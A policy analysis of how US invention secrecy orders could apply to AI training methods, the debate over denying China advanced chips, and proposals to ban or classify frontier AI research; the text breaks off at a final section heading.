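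If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing an application might harm national security, the patent office must let the defence agencies read it. These include the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy (which took over the role of the Atomic Energy Commission) and, since 2003, the Department of Homeland Security. Everyone at these agencies who reads the application must sign a dated acknowledgement. During the review, the office may not publish the application until six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later.

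The legal test depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does not, as with the laboratory's private invention, the agency must conclude that publication *would* be "detrimental to the national security". If it does, the head of the interested agency need only think that publication *might* be. In both cases the Commissioner must issue the order once the agency asks for it. The statute does not define "detrimental to the national security" or tell the agency to weigh the harm against the invention's civilian value. The law still mentions only national security, although the patent office asked the public in 2012 whether it should also withhold patents to protect economic security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

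### What the order forbids

The order covers the invention itself as well as the patent application, according to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, a chapter of its manual for examiners. The laboratory could not describe its training method in a paper or a talk. Unless the order permitted it, the laboratory also could not explain the method to employees who didn't know of it before the date of the order. This would make the method hard to use in a company where many engineers work on each model.

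The laboratory's duties toward people it has already told about the invention depend on their nationality. It must inform US citizens in the United States of the order and the penalties. It must not mention the order to foreign nationals, but must send the patent office each person's name and address, the date of the disclosure and what the person learned. A laboratory with many foreign engineers would therefore have to report some of its own staff to the government without telling them why they could no longer discuss their work.

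Patent office staff delete the application from the electronic files and print it on paper, as USPTO's *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings* directs. They keep secrecy records in a locked vault, according to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), and do not accept petitions about secrecy orders electronically. Examiners with security clearances still judge whether the invention deserves a patent, and USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* requires them to do so in a secure location. If the invention deserves a patent, the office notifies the applicant and the agency, then suspends the case until the order ends.

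There are three types of order:

- Type I works much like an export control. It applies to technology with a military or space use that is sensitive but not classified. The owner can use and disclose the invention at home for legitimate business but may not let the technical details go abroad unlawfully.
- Type II applies to information that is classified, or that the government could classify, when the applicant has a security agreement with the Department of Defense. The applicant handles the invention like any other classified material.
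- Type III, the general order, covers everything else, including requests from agencies outside the Department of Defense. It forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, although it often comes with a permit that relaxes this.

The Californian laboratory would probably receive a Type I or Type III order. If it already did classified work for the Pentagon, Type II would be possible too.

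### Patents abroad and foreign secrecy rules

A patent is valid only in the country that grants it, so inventors usually apply in several, and each application could disclose the invention. Section 184 therefore forbids anyone to file abroad for an invention made in the United States until six months after the US filing, unless the patent office grants a foreign-filing licence. The US application counts as a request for this licence, so most applicants never have to ask separately. Those who want to file abroad before filing in the United States must petition for one. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the USPTO expects about 6,950 such petitions a year, along with 144 from applicants who filed abroad without a licence and want one retroactively. An applicant who files abroad without a licence can lose the right to a US patent, though the law makes exceptions for some honest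 mistakes.

A secrecy order overrides the six-month limit. Under a Type I order, the owner can still apply in whichever of 18 partner countries the order names, because these countries have agreed to keep such applications secret. The 18 include the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Taiwan. The owner cannot apply directly to the European Patent Office, which has no such agreement with the United States.

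Britain and China have comparable powers. The UK Patents Act 1977 lets the patent office forbid publication that might prejudice national security or public safety, while the American test does not include public safety. The government must review a security order within nine months of filing and then every year, and breaking one can bring two years in prison. UK residents need permission to file abroad only for military technology and other sensitive inventions, and can file without it six weeks after filing at home if they have received no order. China's Patent Law is wider, covering inventions that concern national security or other "major interests" of the state. Anyone who completes an invention in China must submit it for a secrecy examination before applying abroad. China also grants secret patents, with a separate office for defence inventions, whereas the United States and Britain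 withhold the patent until the order ends. A Chinese laboratory with the same training method would thus face at least as much control as the Californian one.

### Renewal and appeal

An order lasts one year. The agency can extend it by a year at a time, without limit, if it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2017 that most orders continue year after year. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, the government rescinded an average of 16 orders a year out of about 6,100. One inventor applied for a patent on a cipher device in 1936, and the patent office granted it in 2000.

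The yearly limit does not apply in wartime or during a national emergency declared by the President. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and an order in force during an emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency Truman declared in 1950, during the Korean War, kept orders in force without yearly renewal until 1979. Dozens of declared emergencies are in effect today, mostly as a basis for sanctions. But since 1976 a president who declares an emergency has had to name the statutes it activates, and the patent office still treats orders as lasting one year. A president who named the secrecy statute could presumably suspend the yearly renewal requirement for every order at once.

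The laboratory can petition the patent office to rescind the order. Its best argument would be that the order is futile because someone has already published the method. It would have to attach the publications. It could also offer to remove the sensitive passages, as long as a skilled reader could still make the invention work from what remained. The patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. If the agency refuses, the laboratory has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office.

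The patent office expects only five petitions a year to rescind a secrecy order and twenty to modify one or permit a disclosure. Many orders cover work by military laboratories and their contractors, who may have no objection. Nestor suggests that private inventors have poor chances partly because they may not know what made their application sensitive, so they cannot easily argue against the order. Rescission does not always lead to a patent. When the Federation of American Scientists asked about the 77 orders that ended in fiscal 2018, the patent office had no record of a patent on any of those inventions.

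### Compensation and penalties

An applicant can claim compensation from the agency for the damage the order caused, for the government's use of the invention, or for both. The applicant can file a claim from the time the patent office says it would allow the patent but for the order until six years after the patent issues. If the two sides do not settle, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just compensation. For example, if the agency valued the laboratory's loss at $10 million, it could award at most $7.5 million, and the laboratory would have to sue for anything more.

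Proving the loss is difficult. Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, a talk by a patent attorney, points out that compensation cannot be speculative, but an inventor who never reached the market has no sales to show. An AI laboratory might find the loss easier to prove than most inventors would, since it could estimate what it would have saved on computing. But if the order let it keep using the method internally, it would still get most of that saving. Inventors have also brought lawsuits and made free-speech objections, which raise separate legal questions.

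A person who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. The patent office can also declare the invention abandoned from the date of the violation, and the applicant then forfeits any claim against the government. The criminal penalties are much lighter than those for wilful breaches of export controls. A $10,000 fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but its engineers and managers would still have to take the prison term seriously.

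### How many orders are in force

The patent office releases yearly totals but does not describe the inventions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives these counts for fiscal years, which end on 30 September:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in force at year's end | 5,915 | 5,976 | 6,057 | 6,155 | 6,471 |
| Orders rescinded | 8 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 40 |
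| **New orders** | **45** | **61** | **87** | **125** | **356** |
| Navy | 33 | 41 | 70 | 55 | 168 |
| Air Force | 4 | 7 | 6 | 43 | 113 |
| Army | 2 | 9 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Department of Energy | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Other agencies and foreign origin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 62 |
| Type I | 34 | 36 | 56 | 84 | 145 |
| Type II | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 103 |
| Type III | 4 | 21 | 26 | 26 | 102 |
| Non-defence orders | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
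| John Doe orders | 21 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 0 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356. The Navy and Air Force account for about four-fifths of the increase, and the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews transfers of sensitive technology, accounts for another 44 orders. The reason for the rise is not clear from the counts, but it did not come from private inventors, because none of the new orders was a John Doe order, an order on a private invention in which the government has no property interest. Type II orders, which go to applicants with Pentagon security agreements, rose from 8 to 103.

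Hansen reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an unsigned web page, gives the same numbers and adds that the government issued 102 new orders and rescinded 30. These figures are consistent with the previous year's official total of 6,471, since 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543. If they are right, 2024 was an exception and new orders have fallen back below their 2023 level. No official count for fiscal 2026 appears to be public yet.

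John Doe orders matter most for AI because private companies do most of the leading work. These orders have become less common. In 1991, private inventors received 506 of 774 new secrecy orders, in fields that included semiconductors and software. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported 49 John Doe orders for fiscal 2016. There were 39 and 43 in the next two years, and an average of 15 a year from 2020 to 2024. With about 475,000 patent applications a year, a private applicant's chance of receiving an order is now tiny, although it is presumably much higher in the fields on the review list.

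### Filing, keeping quiet or posting online

The Californian laboratory could be placed under an order only because it applied for a patent. If a second laboratory discovers the same training method and keeps it as a trade secret, the patent office has no application to screen. The second laboratory can use the method, teach it to new staff and publish it whenever it likes, even while the first is under an order, because an order does not bind people who made the invention independently. If the second laboratory later applied for a patent, the existing order would cover its application too.

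A third laboratory posts the method online as soon as the experiments are finished, so a later order would achieve nothing. The laboratory can still apply for a patent, since US law allows an inventor to apply up to a year after publishing. Nestor argues that secrecy orders became less effective when a patent reform that took effect in 2013 widened the exceptions for inventors who disclose before filing. The reform probably changed little for a method posted online, because the earlier law already gave inventors a year. The reform also gave priority to the first inventor to file, which encourages inventors to apply sooner and may bring some inventions to the screeners before publication.

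Even the first laboratory could escape a secrecy order by publishing quickly. The secrecy chapter does not forbid an applicant to publish between filing and receiving an order, so a company can file in the morning and post its paper in the afternoon. The patent office also does not refer inventions made outside the United States to the defence agencies, so if the laboratory's London office had developed the method, British secrecy rules would be the more likely obstacle.

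Chip designers are more exposed because they have many patents. An order could also interrupt production. An American company that designs an AI chip normally sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, and even a Type I order restricts the export of technical details, so the company would need permission to have the chip made unless it could find a suitable factory in the United States. An agency that wanted the chip built would have good reason to grant permission, or not to request an order.

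No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the official counts do not list technologies and the recipient of an order may not be free to discuss the invention. Fischer and colleagues thought in 2021 that agencies were probably already monitoring AI patent applications. The leading companies have since stopped publishing many details of how they train their models, but they keep those methods as trade secrets, so the act still does not cover them. The government would need a broader power over research itself to reach them.

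## Arguments for and against denying China advanced chips

The United States both loosened and tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips in 2026. In January it made it possible for Nvidia to sell the H200 there. In November, while President Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping, it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). People on both sides of the debate say they want the United States to keep its lead in AI, but they disagree about whether withholding chips helps.

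### The case for denial

The fullest recent case comes from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, rests on four premises:

- Compute limits what an AI developer can do. Developers need chips to train models, to test ideas for better algorithms and to serve customers.
- The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, and China cannot yet make enough of its own.
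- The country with the most capable models gains military and political power. The Chinese government would use that power for repression at home and hacking abroad.
- A close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to regulate.

Anthropic concludes that the United States should close the routes by which Chinese developers still get American chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, Quartz reported.

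Anthropic illustrates the third premise with its own model Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had access. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, grants that Chinese rules may oblige AI laboratories to report vulnerabilities to the state, but says it is unclear which companies the rules cover. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

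David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, put a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). He stressed that AI lets a government track and coerce particular people by combining their voice recordings, location, purchases and medical records. He thinks compute will probably decide the contest because China is already strong in engineers, energy and government support.

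Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls, together with action against distillation, could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that the United States would then have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. The lead in years from compute alone is *T* = ln *k* / ln *g*, where *k* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. An elevenfold ratio gives a lead of about 21 months if effective compute grows fourfold a year, 11 months if it grows fifteenfold and 7 months if it grows fiftyfold. The lead would be a year or more only if growth is no more than elevenfold a year. With faster growth, a lead that long would also require Chinese developers to fall behind in algorithms. Anthropic expects this because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments.

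### Would anyone spend the lead on caution?

Some supporters of denial fear unsafe AI as well as Chinese power. Amodei connected the two concerns in an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast. If the two countries are level, he argued, neither has a reason to stop. Opponents of AI safety laws say that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". America can stay ahead by speeding up, but then it has less time to be careful. Holding China back widens the lead without reducing that time. With a two-year lead, Amodei suggested, "maybe" the United States could spend six months making its own systems safe.

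Amodei also said that the plan might be futile and involved "real trade-offs". The reasoning shows that a lead would leave room for caution, but not that anyone would choose to be cautious.

One difficulty with using the lead to slow down is that several competing American companies hold it. A company that paused for six months would lose ground to its domestic rivals however far behind China was. Amodei answered that a single law can bind all American companies, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. The argument therefore requires a domestic safety law as well as chip controls, and supporters of denying China chips do not agree on such a law. Feith told the Senate that strict export controls go well with light regulation at home. Anthropic's *2028* recommends tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and the export of American AI, none of which would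 slow an American developer. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which implies that American companies have not used it to slow down.

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. A six-month pause could use up all of that, so the United States would have to widen its lead before it could give any of it up, and in the meantime its companies would have a reason to hurry. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued, in Semafor's summary, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

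In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which also appeared as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman discussed when the United States could slow its AI development. They thought it could most comfortably do so alone if rivals found it hard to catch up and China was not racing. The case for denying China chips would also be weakest under those conditions. If China was racing, Sullivan and Feldman suggested that both countries agree to hold back, but they expected such an agreement to be fragile.

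Ding doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors to a race sometimes reduces the danger. That result concerns the number of competitors, so it is weak evidence about how a leader behaves when its lead grows. Ding also argues that tighter chip controls make China less willing to cooperate on safety, including on ways to verify how each side uses its chips.

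Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is one modest example of a developer using a head start for safety. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected partners, and it helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The limited release would have achieved much less if a competitor had already been selling a similar model to everyone. However, a developer gives up less by limiting a release than by pausing development, and an American competitor could have ended the head start as easily as a Chinese one.

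### Turning the controls into a non-proliferation regime

The current rules mainly restrict chips according to the buyer's country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which the countries that make advanced chips would withhold them from any state that did not regulate AI development to an agreed standard. An international agency would set the standard and check compliance. It could require risk assessments before the largest training runs, protection of models against theft and independent tests during development.

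The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states that have not accepted international safeguards. Belfield would build the chip version in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers document who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
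3. Chipmakers add hardware features that can, for example, verify a chip's location or limit how many chips work together.
4. Members stop large sales of advanced chips to states outside the system.

Belfield expects the threat to work because chips age quickly, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement also needs only a few active members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

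Belfield raises the objection that the plan would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, although existing controls already do. It would also divide the world into states that are allowed a powerful technology and states that are not, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, and buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent this. The plan might also antagonise China, but Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way to get advanced chips, whereas the 2024 controls offered none. That reply is weaker now that Chinese companies can apply for the H200 without their government accepting any AI safeguards.

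Unlike ordinary denial, the plan would also require the United States to meet the same standard as everyone else. It is therefore the only version of denial whose rules require caution. This requirement may also be the main obstacle to the plan, since many American supporters of chip controls want little regulation at home.

### Chinese substitutes

Opponents of denial argue that it helps China build the industry that the United States wants to hold back. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) makes this case. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. In its account, Chinese developers five years earlier relied on Nvidia's chips and wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Because no company can build a billion-dollar business on a supply that the next rule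 may cut off, many turned to domestic suppliers, and Huawei gained customers for whom it no longer had to compete with Nvidia. Huawei improved its chips, and makers of software and networking equipment began to design for them.

Castro accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use weaker technology. The objection is that a few years' delay is not worthwhile if it produces a stronger competitor. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang likewise says restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a technology consultant at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, extends the argument to chipmaking machines. He says that every Chinese factory without access to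 foreign tools becomes an incubator for Chinese toolmakers.

Supporters of denial reply that China was going to build up its own chip industry anyway. Sullivan (2026) says in *The Tech High Ground* that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before Washington considered the controls. Feith notes that China came to dominate or supply itself in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail even though no comparable American controls provoked it.

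These replies show that the Chinese government wanted substitutes. Castro's argument is mainly about Chinese companies, which preferred Nvidia's chips until they could no longer count on getting them. The controls may well have brought customers to Huawei that state subsidies alone could not. But Castro also reports that Chinese agencies and industry associations now often oppose a return to American suppliers even when the US government allows sales. If so, lifting the controls would not reverse the shift to Chinese suppliers.

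The more persuasive reply is that the controls buy time. Amodei told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period for AI would come between 2026 and 2030. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that nobody could have kept China dependent on Western technology for ever. He thinks what matters is how the United States uses the time the controls buy.

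Both effects can occur together. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) reported that Chinese analysts expected tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing power to some extent. The analysts also thought that demand for cheap AI services could speed the shift to domestic chips.

### Lost revenue and influence

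Denying China chips also costs American companies sales. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, cites work by Federal Reserve economists on American export controls since 2010. They found that affected American companies lost an average of about $1 billion each in market value, or $158 billion in total, while the Chinese targets lost $18 billion. The American companies' revenue fell by an average of 8.9 percent. The group argues that lower profits lead to less research, so the controls erode the lead they are meant to protect.

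These figures cover more than a decade of controls and many products, so they are a weak guide to AI chips. Nvidia can also find other buyers for most of the chips it cannot sell to China. Makers of chipmaking machines have fewer alternatives, because China buys so much of their output. Triolo expects the controls to cripple American firms in that industry.

The effect of export controls on American influence is harder to measure. Castro says that every developer who learns to program for Chinese chips contributes less to American platforms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang 2026).

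Feith replies that chip sales in China are the wrong measure of influence. American companies also sell cloud services, models and applications, and Chinese competitors could use American chips to take those markets from them. Anthropic adds that if Chinese customers could meet their needs with American chips, Huawei would have more of its own to export to poorer countries, along with cheap Chinese models. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, both have money at stake.

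### Better software in place of better chips

Another objection is that developers can compensate for a shortage of hardware. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the code that the Chinese company Tencent published with its language model Hunyuan-Large. Tencent had trained the model on the H20. The company used a design in which only part of the model works on each input, calculated with lower-precision numbers and spread the model across many chips. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software can defeat controls based on hardware thresholds.

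A few months later, Amodei said that the H20 was not suitable for training, which Tencent's example contradicts. But the H20 was still a legally sold American design, so the case is better evidence that the threshold was too loose than that a developer can do without good chips.

Chatham House concludes more broadly that developers will find a way round any single control. It wants the United States and its allies to add other restrictions, including identity checks on cloud customers and limits on who may query advanced models and at what scale. It also criticises Washington for changing course so often that allied countries cannot plan.

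Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of chips but cannot replace them. A developer with ten times as many chips can use the same improvement and gain just as much from it. Researchers also need chips to test ideas for new improvements. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that each advance at the frontier takes more compute, while matching an older model takes less every year. Sanders expects China to remain a fast follower as long as America has far more compute.

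This answers the objection if the goal is to keep the United States ahead, but it is a weaker answer if the goal is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because a fast follower acquires them too.

### A race without a finish line

The Internet Governance Project objects to the idea of an AI race. In its view, the Biden administration treated AI like the atomic bomb, as if the first country to reach superintelligence would hold supreme power. The group expects only gradual gains and doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war. It points out that the United States had better weapons and intelligence than Iran in their recent war but could not remove the regime or keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

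Ding supports this with history. Electricity and other technologies with many uses took decades to transform economies and armies, and the countries that adopted them widely gained most. Chatham House also thinks much of the benefit will go to whoever gets models into use fastest.

Supporters of denying China advanced chips can make their case without assuming that the AI contest will end, and some of them reject that assumption. Anthropic says the word "race" is misleading because the contest will continue. Sullivan writes that the contest "has no end date" but still wants tight controls on a small number of the most sensitive technologies.

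The two sides disagree about how much a temporary lead is worth. Anthropic says that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that the evidence for this comes from the short development cycles of the war in Ukraine, and that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers that had AI write all its code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the results, and a whole army would presumably take longer to adapt.

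Chips still matter even if adoption is slow, because a country that wants AI in every office and factory needs a great deal of compute to run it. Triolo thinks China can get good enough results for this purpose by using a larger number of weaker chips.

### How near superintelligence is

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the case for denying China advanced chips depends on how soon superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, will arrive. If it is only a few years away and requires the best American chips, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage, and the strictest controls might be justified. If it is not close, the controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave that market to Chinese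 suppliers. The commentary concluded in February 2026 that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that the leading models were becoming interchangeable, so it favoured looser controls.

Brookings took this framing partly from Sullivan and Feldman, but their essay asks two further questions: how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier. For a China that is racing, they judge chip controls as follows:

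| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is achievable** | Tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them | Useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they buy some time |
| **Progress levels off** | Still valuable for slowing China, if they do not hinder American sales elsewhere | Little benefit, and possibly harmful |

On this view, a plateau in AI progress would justify selling the chips only if China could easily copy American advances.

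The belief in a plateau now looks mistaken. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than two months after the Brookings commentary, and forecasters sharply shortened their timelines in November 2026. The forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported that another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

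These forecasts support strict controls by the Brookings commentary's own reasoning. They also weaken the objection about substitutes, because a Chinese chip industry that matures in the late 2030s would come too late to affect who gets there first.

Short timelines create problems for denial as well. Chips already in Chinese hands will keep working, and the new remote-access rule has little time to make a difference before 2028. If progress speeds up, the same shortage of compute would delay China by fewer months. There would also be little time to pass laws that could make developers use a lead to proceed more cautiously. Belfield thinks a non-proliferation regime could take years or decades to build.

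Ding distrusts such forecasts. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and in its paper Anthropic now expects it by 2028. The November forecasts are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because two groups outside the leading laboratories moved their dates earlier. But those forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, while Ding's main claim is about how long countries take to turn an ability into power. If that takes a decade, the long-term drawbacks of the controls matter more.

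### Selling chips a generation behind

A middle position between full denial and free trade is that the United States should sell China good chips but keep the best. Triolo calls this a sliding scale. The limit would rise as chips improved, so China could buy more powerful chips each year, but always older ones than American companies use. Sullivan rejected this approach in 2022 in favour of keeping as large a lead as possible. President Trump returned to something like it by approving sales of the H200 to China, which was more than 18 months behind the newest chips.

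According to Triolo, supporters of the approach, including Huang and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argue that sales to China help pay for American research. They say sales also keep software for American chips coming from Chinese programmers, who Huang says are nearly half of the world's AI developers. They add that sales let American companies see what is happening in China's AI industry and give Beijing less reason to retaliate. Triolo adds that officials could stop chasing smugglers of outdated chips and concentrate on those smuggling the newest ones.

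Feith replies that a chip's age is the wrong test. The H200 is behind Nvidia's latest products but far ahead of anything China can make in quantity, so each one adds to the computing power China could otherwise have. By total processing performance, about 2.3 H200s are enough to match one B200. Using more chips raises the electricity bill, but China has plenty of cheap power. A rule that only keeps China a generation behind would do little to limit its total compute unless it also capped the number of chips.

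Keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology has also proved difficult. American officials spoke openly of getting them "addicted" to it, and Triolo thinks Beijing probably responded by telling companies not to buy the H20. Feith noted in June that China had received no H200s as of April. Selling chips can hardly keep Chinese developers dependent if their government refuses the chips to avoid that dependence. Supporters of the sliding scale could answer that Beijing learned to refuse them because of years of restrictions.

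### Questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much weight to give to American profits or Chinese repression. Much of it depends on questions that evidence could answer:

- How many months does a shortage of chips cost a Chinese developer, after smuggling, rented chips, better software and distillation?
- Would Chinese companies buy fewer Huawei chips if they could count on American ones, or would Beijing steer them to Huawei anyway?
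- Can Chinese chipmakers produce enough good chips before AI reaches the abilities that supporters of denial fear?
- Once AI can do most AI research, will followers catch up faster or fall further behind?
- How long does an army or an economy take to make use of a more capable model: weeks, as Anthropic believes, or decades, as Ding's history suggests?
- Would American companies or the US government slow down if they had a lead of a year or two?

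## Arguments for and against making AI research secret

Chip controls become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models on fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to find clusters a third as large each year to catch the training of an equally capable model. Training a model with 10^24 operations takes about two years on a set of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. After four years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days.

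Some people therefore want governments to control training methods as well as chips. Secrecy orders are a poor tool for this because they do not cover trade secrets. Three broader proposals have appeared since 2024. One would ban some research, and the other two would mainly keep research results from outsiders.

### A treaty that bans some research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. These limits are low enough that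 the ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

The draft also restricts research into:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across scattered chips, outside monitored facilities
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international body would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which would have to stop. Member states could not fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

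Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as the steady trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could undermine the limits on training with little warning.

To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviews would not reveal research that AI systems do themselves. When they wrote the draft, AI did not obviously seem able to do much of this research. The AI Futures Project now expects that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human researchers.

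The draft by Scher and colleagues cites the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent, but the resemblance is limited. A secrecy order hides an existing invention and does not stop other people from working on the same problem. The 1975 Asilomar conference, which the draft also cites, is a closer match because biologists there agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, although their agreement was voluntary.

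The plan would not work unilaterally because it aims to stop dangerous AI everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

### Research that is secret from the start

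Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe a scheme that the United States could adopt without other countries. A licensing system would control the release of AI models, and research classification would control the findings behind them. Government agencies could classify kinds of AI research, including at private companies and universities. Researchers could publish classified findings only after the government declassified them, and anyone who published earlier would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information.

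Mark and Scher think this scheme could keep dangerous methods from terrorists and other malicious actors, and valuable methods from rival countries, though they do not specifically endorse making it a priority.

Advocates of secrecy take the Atomic Energy Act as their model. Under the act, information about how to make nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whereas other information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Restricted data stays secret until the government decides that publishing it would be safe. This "born secret" doctrine applies even to information produced by someone who has never seen a government document.

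Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. A person who communicates restricted data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States can go to prison. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. It did so in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the “born secret” doctrine.

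An AI version of the law might cover the same training methods and chip designs as the MIRI draft. If an engineer found a way to halve the cost of training, the method would then be secret from the moment of discovery. Unlike a secrecy order, the law would also cover trade secrets and academic work that nobody tries to patent.

Deciding what to keep secret would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the same for a medical one. Even in the nuclear field, Congress had to change the law in 1954 so that private companies could use some restricted data to build a civilian industry. An AI scheme would need similar permissions from the start, because private companies do most of the research. Officials would also have to recognise important ideas early. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to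 translate languages, and a reviewer might well have let them publish it.

A new law could not hide research that is already public. Mark and Scher give the example of nuclear physics, where scientists began to withhold results shortly before the Manhattan Project, but after the basic science of the atomic bomb had been published.

### Models that may already be restricted data

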